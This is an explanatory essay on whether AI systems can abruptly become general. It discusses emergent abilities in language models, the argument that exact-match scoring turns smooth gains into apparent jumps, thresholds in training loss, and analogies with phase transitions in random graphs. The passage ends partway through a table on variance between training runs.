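# Whether Narrow AI Systems Can Become General Through a Sudden Transition

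## What it would mean for a narrow system to become general

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the twentieth century did one job each. One program played chess, another sorted letters by postcode, and neither could do the other's job. Since about 2020, developers have trained large neural networks on broad collections of text and images, and a single network can translate, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry. Some people have long claimed that a system's abilities can broaden suddenly in this way. They argue that a learning system built for limited tasks changes in kind once it is large, varied or connected enough, and can then handle tasks that nobody built it for.

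In that form, the claim leaves open what is increased (such as the size of the network, the variety of the data or the number of connections) and what changes as a result. The change has to be sharp enough to count as "sudden" and broad enough to count as "general". Researchers measure sharpness and breadth in different ways, which causes much of their disagreement.

### Narrow and general systems

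A narrow system performs well only on the tasks its makers built or trained it for and on close variants of them. A chess program is the standard example. It can beat any human player, and it can cope with a game where one side starts without a rook, because the pieces still move in the same way. It cannot play draughts or write a letter until someone writes new code or trains it again. A general system performs well across many different kinds of task and can learn new ones that nobody prepared it for. A capable human adult, for example, can cook, read a map, settle a quarrel and pick up an unfamiliar job in a few weeks.

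The definition needs both breadth and the ability to learn. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) warns that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to satisfying a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on breadth alone. A thousand specialised programs behind one menu would be broad but would learn nothing. General-purpose hardware does not meet the definition either. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called digital computers universal because one of them can mimic any machine that moves between definite states. But, as he noted, someone must program the computer afresh for each machine, so its versatility comes from the programmer.

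A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, is hard to classify as either narrow or general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard and divides cognition into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points for mathematics, up from 4, and 7 points for solving novel problems on the spot, up from 0. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience. This unevenness makes GPT-5 a borderline case, because it was far broader than a chess program but lacked an ability that almost every adult has.

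Generality may be a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a dispute on this point. Morris and colleagues (2023) sorted systems into two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that breadth is not binary and proposed five levels, with the highest for a system that can do all human cognitive tasks in every domain. If they are right, a "sudden transition to generality" can only mean a rapid increase on some scale of breadth, and anyone who claims such a transition has to specify the scale.

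*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects humans as the standard for generality, on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. This objection is fair if "general" means "unlimited", but it is weaker against the definition above, which assumes only that an adult is good at many different things and can learn more.

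### What training changes

A neural network starts as a mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The average prediction error, which training reduces, is called the training loss. For a language model, the usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was 1/2, 2.30 if it was 1/10, and 0 if it was 1.

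A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of model size, data or computing power. A common form is L = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that remains however many parameters are added, and A and α are constants fitted to measurements. With α = 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the part of the loss above E. The loss falls smoothly, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on emergence that performance on individual tasks is choppier than the ability to predict text. The puzzle is why performance on a task can improve suddenly while the loss improves gradually.

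In-context learning is learning a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a user might type three invented words with their invented plurals, then a fourth word alone. If the model forms the fourth plural on the same pattern, it has learned the rule from the input. This is the closest a language model comes to learning a task that nobody prepared it for. But the model loses what it learned once the input is gone, which is one way to understand the score of zero for memory storage.

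### A phase transition in a random graph

Physicists use precise terms for abrupt change. The control variable is the quantity that someone increases, such as temperature. The order parameter is the quantity that someone measures to determine which side of a transition a system is on. A phase transition is a change in a system's organisation at a critical value of the control variable, and it becomes sharper as the system grows. The random graph, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi introduced around 1960, is a simple model with all of these features.

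A random graph consists of N points, called nodes, with pairs of them linked at random so that each node has c links on average. A cluster is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. The control variable is c. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* uses the share S of nodes in the largest cluster as the order parameter.

A short argument gives S. A node lies outside the largest cluster only if it has no link to any of the SN nodes inside. Each such link exists with probability c/N, so the chance that all of them are missing is (1 − c/N)^(SN), which approaches exp(−cS) as N grows. The share of nodes outside is 1 − S, and therefore

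S = 1 − exp(−cS).

This is the form in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, by Newman, Strogatz and Watts. S = 0 always solves it. To find out when a second solution exists, *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) draws the two sides as curves. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side leaves zero with slope c and then flattens. If c is below 1, the curve starts out beneath the line and never meets it again. If c is above 1, the curve starts out above the line and has to cross it further along. Solving the equation for a few values gives these figures:

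| Average links per node, c | Share of nodes in the largest cluster, S | Average cluster size for nodes outside the giant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

The last column, the average size of the small clusters, comes from a companion formula, 1/(1 − c + cS). S rises steeply but continuously from zero at c = 1, so the abrupt change is in its slope. The average size of the small clusters grows from 2 to 10 as c goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and grows without limit as c approaches 1. An observer who measured the small clusters would therefore see the change coming, even though S stays at zero until the threshold.

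The transition is sharper in larger graphs. Newman explains that below the threshold, the average cluster stays the same size as the graph grows, so its share of the nodes shrinks towards zero. Above the threshold, the giant cluster grows in proportion to the graph, while the other clusters, according to *Introduction to graphs*, reach only the order of ln N nodes in a graph of N nodes. The two regimes are therefore hard to distinguish in a graph of twenty nodes but easy to distinguish in a graph of a million.

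A random graph has no tasks and does not learn, so anyone who applies the model to AI must explain what the nodes and links stand for. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, who predicted in 1987 that large AI systems would change suddenly as their parts became more connected, had a plausible candidate for c. Language models have no equally clear candidate. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out that a physicist's control variable is typically a single number such as temperature, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a language-model plot stands for a mass of interdependent text, the interacting parameters of a network in training, or both. They also doubt that the abilities of these models have clear phases.

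### Critical size, from Turing to Anderson

The idea that a mind might have a threshold is older than the random graph. Turing raised it while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away if the pile is below critical size but keeps growing if the pile is large enough. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a smallish proportion are supercritical and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

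The arithmetic is the same as for the random graph. If each idea prompts r further ideas on average, the total, including the first idea, is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. This gives 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9, as in the first rows of the table. But this threshold concerns how readily a mind produces ideas, and a mind could produce endless ideas about chess and none about anything else. Turing did not rely on the comparison, which he classed among "recitations tending to produce belief". As a practical approach, he proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected about a billion binary digits of storage to be enough for his imitation game.

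In lectures in the late 1940s, John von Neumann proposed that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of elementary parts can build only simpler machines, while one above that minimum can build machines as complex as itself or more so. He wanted to explain why machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, yet simple organisms have had far more complex descendants. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but conceded that he had no good estimate and that the idea would stay vague until someone defined complexity properly.

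The slogan "more is different" comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" (quoted in *Fifty years of 'More is different'*). Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, for example, but nobody can infer the field of chemistry from them. The sharp transitions Anderson described occur, strictly speaking, only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and he was wary of comparing simple matter with the complexity of biology or culture. His slogan spread more widely than this caution, and CSET traces the essay's influence through a blog post by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt to the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities" in AI.

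### Four claims that often run together

Fertile ideas, machines that build machines and new laws at larger scales are all quite distinct from the ability to handle many different kinds of tasks. Modern discussions are similarly imprecise. The claim that a model has suddenly become general may mean any of four things, and each requires different evidence.

The most modest claim is that one task improves suddenly. For example, models might fail at three-digit addition below a certain size and succeed above it. To show this, researchers need a series of models that differ only in size, with sizes close enough together to distinguish a jump from gradual improvement. They also need to check that the jump still appears when they score the answers differently. Even a real jump in addition would not imply anything about other tasks, such as translation.

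The claim that performance on many tasks improves together is a bigger one. Supporting it requires scores from many models on many unlike tasks, and a pattern in those scores, such as a general factor (a single statistical component that accounts for much of the variation across the tests). In the figures from Hendrycks and colleagues, seven of the ten abilities improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and three did not change. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a developer can raise seven scores by adding training material for each ability separately. Transfer, in which training a model on one task also improves its performance on another, would be stronger evidence.

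Another claim is that the system gains the ability to learn new tasks. High scores on familiar tests cannot establish this. Researchers need tasks that are demonstrably absent from the training data, and they need to record how performance grows with the number of examples, because a system that learns a task from five examples learns far more efficiently than one that needs five million. François Chollet's 2019 definition, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes, also equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what the system started with and how hard the generalisation is. To show that the ability arises through a transition, researchers would also have to find that systems below some threshold lack it. The main obstacle is practical. Krakauer and colleagues note that outsiders typically do not know what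 a language model's training data contained, and so cannot easily rule out memorised examples or shortcuts.

Showing that general intelligence appears requires all of this and an agreed definition of general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* finds that no existing family of definitions is operationally satisfactory on its own. Even if a system passes a list of tests, a critic can always say that the list is incomplete or that a bundle of narrow skills was enough to pass. At a minimum, a persuasive case would show breadth across unlike tasks, the learning of new ones, and some sign that a shared capacity produces both, all within a short range of the control variable. The plots that started the current debate showed accuracy on individual benchmarks, which is directly relevant to the first claim but only remotely relevant to this one.

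### Three senses of "emergence"

Writers on AI have made the confusion worse by using "emergence" for abilities that nobody planned, for abilities that appear suddenly, and for organisation that lets a system be described in new terms at a higher level.

If "emergent" means "unplanned", every ability of a neural network is emergent. Programmers specify how the network learns but not how it should produce a result, so its abilities are "discovered, not designed", a phrase that CSET repeats. This sense therefore doesn't distinguish remarkable abilities from the rest. In the narrower 2022 usage, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones does not predict it.

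The sense from complexity science has a different centre. A physicist can describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, or by a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. If the short description predicts the flow without any reference to molecules, the fluid has emergent properties. Krakauer and colleagues want to keep the word for cases of this type, and they hold that it typically applies when at least some of five conditions are met:

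- Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation, which has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously at some value of a control variable, and the new organisation again permits a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and exploits them to work more accurately or efficiently.
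- Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" of functions in which it encodes regularities.
- Generalisation: capabilities that arose from one task serve to solve different tasks.

On this account a jump in performance is neither required nor enough. A program that works only once its author has added the final control loop will improve discontinuously, and nothing has emerged. In the other direction, researchers trained a network only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They had not varied the scale of anything. (Even that case is shaky. A later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.)

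Krakauer and colleagues add a reason for special caution with language models. In a crystal, simple molecules produce the structure by interacting. A language model learns from text that people have already filled with an immense amount of structure, and training adjusts each parameter individually to fit it. The more of the world that text describes, the less surprising it is when a model displays some piece of it. Determining whether anything has emerged therefore requires looking inside the network as well as at the model's behaviour.

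That is a demanding standard. Researchers understand the internals of large models poorly, so for now they often won't be able to show that a model meets it, whatever the model can do. The standard also addresses a different question from the one that worries policymakers. If models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws, an example CSET uses, that would be worrying even without a compact description of the network.

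Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. An emergent capability is success at a task that depends on the right sort of new internal structure. Emergent intelligence is the use of such compact structures across a broad range of problems, usually through analogy, as when physicists carry the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A pocket calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic but cannot turn any of them into something new. A good mathematician may be bad at calculation and still explain more and more with a modest stock of ideas. They think language models show emergent capability at best.

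Part of their case rests on an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both could develop a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, that let them infer which set of pairings applied. Humans could also acquire the same pattern within minutes from a spoken instruction. They write that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of change in a language model. In-context learning seems an obvious candidate, since a few sentences of input can immediately change what a model does. It would qualify only if the input creates a new organisation inside the network, rather than activating a skill the model learned in training.

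Their insistence on efficiency is easier to dispute. They reserve "intelligence" for solving problems quickly, with few concepts and little energy. A machine that handled many different tasks but used enormous amounts of electricity to learn new ones would be general under the definition given earlier, yet they would still not call it intelligent.

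## Sudden gains on single tasks, and how a test can produce them

The current debate about sudden abilities started with graphs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which plotted published results from several groups, showing each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. The paper introduced the 2022 definition of an emergent ability. On a graph, the score for such an ability stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold, then climbs well above that level.

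They also called this pattern a phase transition and cited Huberman and Hogg. The graphs cannot confirm a phase transition in the physicist's sense. That would require checking whether the change gets sharper in larger systems, which is not possible here because system size is already the variable being changed.

### The curves of 2022

The graphs covered five families of language models: GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind. Models in a family share a design and differ mainly in size. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples. The eight tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, a 57-subject exam called MMLU, and Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

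The model size at which scores rose sharply varied by task and model family. On arithmetic, GPT-3's scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

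The sharpness of the curves is harder to judge because the models were far apart in size. The Gopher results go from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, and the GPT-3 results from 13 billion to 175 billion. A score that is higher at the larger size might rise steadily across the sizes in between. The size needed to beat chance also varied between model families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because it had better training data.

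Many tasks showed no jump. Two members of the team sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. They listed 25 as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA and more with PaLM, but classed several simple arithmetic tasks as improving smoothly.

### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

The best-known example is three-digit addition. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, OpenAI tested eight sizes of model on the same 2,000 random problems, with 50 worked examples in the input, and accepted only answers that were right in every digit. All six models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters scored below 1%. The 13-billion model scored 8.4%, and the 175-billion model scored 80.4% in the paper's appendix and 80.2% in its main text. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose sharply one model size earlier, from 12% at 6.7 billion parameters to 56% at 13 billion.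 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives matching figures for three-digit addition of about 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, and credits them to a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues.

The researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the sums. They found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training data, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. But the largest model's score depended heavily on the prompt, rising from 34.2% with no worked examples to 65.5% with one.

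Much smaller models can now add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, without special training in arithmetic, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores 100% on simple addition and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion scores 98.5%. The change in GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters therefore did not mark the size a network needs for addition.

### How exact scoring steepens a curve

Wei and colleagues anticipated an objection to their graphs. Exact scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so small improvements could accumulate unnoticed until whole answers start to be correct. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this objection into a mathematical model in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

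A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Suppose that its average error per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss = (c/N)^α,

where c and α are positive constants. By the definition of the loss, the model then gives the correct token a probability of

p = exp(−loss),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that an answer has K tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one token makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is

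p^K = exp(−K × loss).

A researcher could instead use the token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is roughly K(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a ten-token answer the two scores compare as follows:

| Accuracy per token, p | Share of answers that match exactly, p^10 | Average number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − p) |
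|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 increases the exact-match score by only 0.11, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, an improvement half as large, increases the score by 0.49. A researcher who saw only the middle column might conclude that the ability was missing at first and then appeared quickly, although the model had been making fewer and fewer mistakes all along.

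Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems, so it appears to have no ability. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the rise looks more abrupt when few large models are tested, as in the Gopher and GPT-3 families, which have gaps between model sizes.

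Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation because their answers aren't long, which is partly why Wei and colleagues had called the metric explanation incomplete. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these tests are usually graded all or nothing. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.49 scores 0, and one that gives it 0.51 scores 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24. However, the score on a whole test jumps only if the probability of the right option passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size.

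The formula does not guarantee a sudden rise. With α = 0.3, raising accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.95 would take nearly four tenfold increases in parameters, a wider range than the whole GPT-3 family covers. A jump between neighbouring models requires accuracy per token on the task itself to improve much faster than that.

### When token errors depend on one another

Schaeffer and colleagues state that the independence assumption is false, and they concede that a model's error rate varies from token to token. They keep independence and a constant error rate as approximations.

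At the same accuracy per token, the exact-match score can vary widely with how errors are distributed across answers. Suppose a model gives ten-token answers with an accuracy of 0.9 per token. If errors are independent, the exact-match score is about 0.35. If one answer in ten is wrong in every token and the rest are perfect, the score is 0.9. If every answer contains exactly one error, the score is 0. When errors are bunched as in the second case, the exact-match score equals the accuracy per token, so it can jump only if the accuracy per token does.

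Errors in addition do tend to occur together. The sum of 556 and 497 is 1053, but a model that never carries writes 943 and gets only the last digit right. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that as the numbers grow, models start to reply with something that isn't a number, which makes the whole answer wrong at once. It also notes that language models split large numbers into tokens in unpredictable ways, so K may differ between two sums of the same length. Llama 3, however, has single tokens for numbers such as 147. If the whole answer is one token, K is 1 and exact scoring causes no distortion.

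GPT-3's results also don't fit a constant error rate. The largest model scored 80% on three-digit sums, as it would if it got each digit right 93% of the time. At that rate, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit sums, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%. Its accuracy per digit must therefore have fallen as the sums got longer.

Calculating per-digit accuracy from the exact-match score gives a rough idea of how much of the jump comes from the scoring. For a three-digit answer with independent errors, per-digit accuracy is the cube root of the exact-match score.

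| GPT-3 model, parameters | Exact answers on three-digit addition | Accuracy per digit that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 0.11 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.18 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 0.44 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.93 |

These estimates are crude because about half the sums have four digits, GPT-3's tokens don't correspond to digits, and the smallest model got only three problems right. Still, the last column rises far less sharply than the middle one, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But accuracy per digit also rises unevenly. It stays close to the 0.1 of random guessing while the model grows more than fiftyfold, then doubles when the model only doubles in size.

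Wei and colleagues found something similar when they measured LaMDA's loss on three tasks that required written answers. The loss fell even among models whose exact-match scores were near zero, as the metric explanation predicts, but the curve had an "elbow" at the model size where the scores rose sharply. Exact scoring therefore seems to explain much of the jump in addition scores, but probably not all of it.

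### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

If the scoring causes a jump, scoring the same answers differently should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using answers from the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. For answers of four or five digits, performance rose abruptly with model size under exact scoring, but gradually when the same answers were scored by token edit distance. They then generated more test problems and found that even the small models beat chance under exact scoring. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which is consistent with p^K.

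Berti and colleagues think this proves less than it seems to. They see irregularities in the supposedly smooth curves and object that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the fit to their model by eye. They also note that the graph with the extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. A logarithmic axis is a reasonable way to show that small models score above zero, but it does not show that the later rise was gradual. There is a 26-fold gap between the two largest models, so little can be inferred about the shape of the curve between them.

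For tasks beyond arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if abilities appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric. They computed an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, it appeared under 4, and two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

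The survey of metrics is suggestive, but it depends on several choices. Berti and colleagues say that the survey counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would get an emergence score of 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. They add that the LaMDA check covered three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the original metric. The 92% figure also needs a baseline, because a metric used for many tasks will account for many of the claimed abilities even if it does nothing to create them.

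Jumps may also arise by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough for some jumps to appear by luck.

The two sides disagree most directly about partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three of the BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that reward partly correct answers, such as BLEU, which counts the runs of words that an answer shares with a reference text. The jumps remained, so they concluded that exact scoring did not fully explain them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU is also a sharp metric. In their simulations it fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and it can be zero for a short answer that matches perfectly. Partial credit alone does not make a metric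 linear, so the remaining jumps do not settle whether the choice of metric produced them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt change. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply. Networks that read handwritten digits improved smoothly on single digits but seemed to jump when they had to read, say, ten out of ten correctly to score a point. The digits in such a set are unrelated, so the independence assumption is much safer here than in addition. A third experiment, with handwritten characters from many alphabets, showed the same pattern.

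The vision experiments show that a choice of metric is enough to produce an apparent jump, but they cannot show that it produced the jumps in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper says only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

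### When only an exact answer will do

Even if the underlying improvement is smooth, the person using the system may care most about the jump in exact success. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so the token edit distance is small, but the answer is off by 7,000. Niroula, in a note on the debate, cites Wei's point that exactness matters in arithmetic. He adds that most of the problems people care about, including weather forecasts and diagnoses from medical scans, depend non-linearly on the error per token.

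Long tasks make the difference larger. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake in any of them ruins it, and the mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. The two systems look almost the same on a graph of accuracy per step, but an employer, or an attacker who needs a working exploit for a software flaw, would find that only the second usually works.

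This reply is convincing about consequences, so the word "mirage" is no reassurance about dangerous abilities. But it doesn't show that anything inside the network changed in kind at the threshold. Someone who tracks accuracy per step may still see a jump in completed jobs coming, provided that accuracy stays on trend and its relation to success holds.

### What the metric argument leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about how suddenly abilities appear, not whether larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot. By any sensible score, the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-3 cannot add three-digit numbers and the 175-billion-parameter version usually can. One of the reasons Wei gives in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* for finding emergent abilities notable is that developers never specify them, and that reason does not depend on how suddenly they appear.

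The formula also assumes that accuracy per token rises, without explaining why a larger model gets more digits right. The model might have learned to carry, combined several simpler skills, or seen more sums. A smooth average could hide any of these. Berti and colleagues describe later studies in which some jumps still appear under continuous scoring, track the training loss, or vary between training runs.

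Berti and colleagues find in their survey that "emergent abilities" now has several meanings. The definition from Wei and colleagues is the most common in academic papers. In the media, the term often means in-context learning, or any ability that next-word training produces without anyone specifying it. The two uses overlap because the 2022 graphs relied so heavily on few-shot prompting. The survey describes a 2023 study in which Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks without worked examples in the input, and found performance clearly above guessing on only two of the tasks. Berti and colleagues doubt that this result holds for newer, much stronger models.

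Berti and colleagues follow Krakauer and colleagues in assessing abilities by looking inside the network. They ask whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with that mechanism changes the model's behaviour, and whether a description of the mechanism predicts the behaviour without referring to individual weights. Researchers have begun to gather such evidence for a few abilities, but not yet for most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

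## Which jumps remain, and whether they can be predicted

Exact scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden, but some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 language models by the probability each gave to the correct option. The curve became smooth for questions in Persian, but still rose sharply past a certain amount of training compute for MMLU and arithmetic. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, remained under a probability-based score. These jumps need another explanation, and they raise the question of whether anyone could have forecast them from smaller models.

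### Thresholds in training loss

The graphs of 2022 plotted scores against training compute, which is an imperfect guide to how much a model has learned. Two models can use the same compute and end up with different losses if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against training loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. At regular intervals they saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 12 tasks.

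On each test, the three models got about the same score when they had the same loss, regardless of their size. On eight tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of maths word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.11.

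A loss threshold can explain why the size thresholds of 2022 differed between model families. Suppose that an ability appears when the loss falls below η, and that the loss follows the scaling law L = E + A/N^α. The model then needs

N > (A/(η − E))^(1/α)

parameters. A family trained on more text has a lower loss at each size, so it passes η with fewer parameters. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, after training on more and better-filtered text. They propose replacing size with loss in the definition from Wei and colleagues, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

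They also tried continuous metrics on the two exams, and the threshold remained. They warn that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. In their version, which adds up the squared errors over all four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 is still guessing, but it scores 0.75, which is much better. By their reckoning, the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues drew for LaMDA mostly show this kind of improvement, and only the largest model did better than uniform guessing.

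Scores start to climb at the loss threshold of 2.2 but do not jump, so the change is less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests. Similarly, the largest cluster in a random graph starts to grow gradually at one link per node. Plotting scores against loss also makes it possible to compare models of different sizes at the same loss, and a phase transition should look sharper in the larger ones. The three models, which span a twentyfold range of sizes, followed the same curve. This is weak evidence against a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because there are only three models and the scores are noisy.

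The threshold shared by four tests is more interesting, because it might mean that many abilities arrive together. But two of the tests are exams in the same format, and the other two contain the same problems in different languages. The continuous metrics covered only the exams, where part of the jump may come from models learning to reply with a valid option letter. Du and colleagues could not check the threshold on other model families, because the largest model in Pythia, an openly released family, never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints were not available. Loss also depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so the 2.2 threshold is not universal.

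### Training the same model again

Du and colleagues trained each of their three main models once. However, training begins with random weights and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed sets these random choices, so a second run with a different seed produces a different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in seed.

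In their main experiment, the researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The task included hints that marked the position of each digit, and the models wrote their answers backwards, which makes carrying easier. The researchers trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster, and larger models landed in the high cluster more often. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token of the answer.

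To see how this pattern can look like a jump, suppose a run either fails and scores 0 or succeeds and scores 90, and each doubling in size raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Median score over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 36 | 0 | 0 |
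| 4 | 60% | 54 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 80% | 72 | 90 | 90 |

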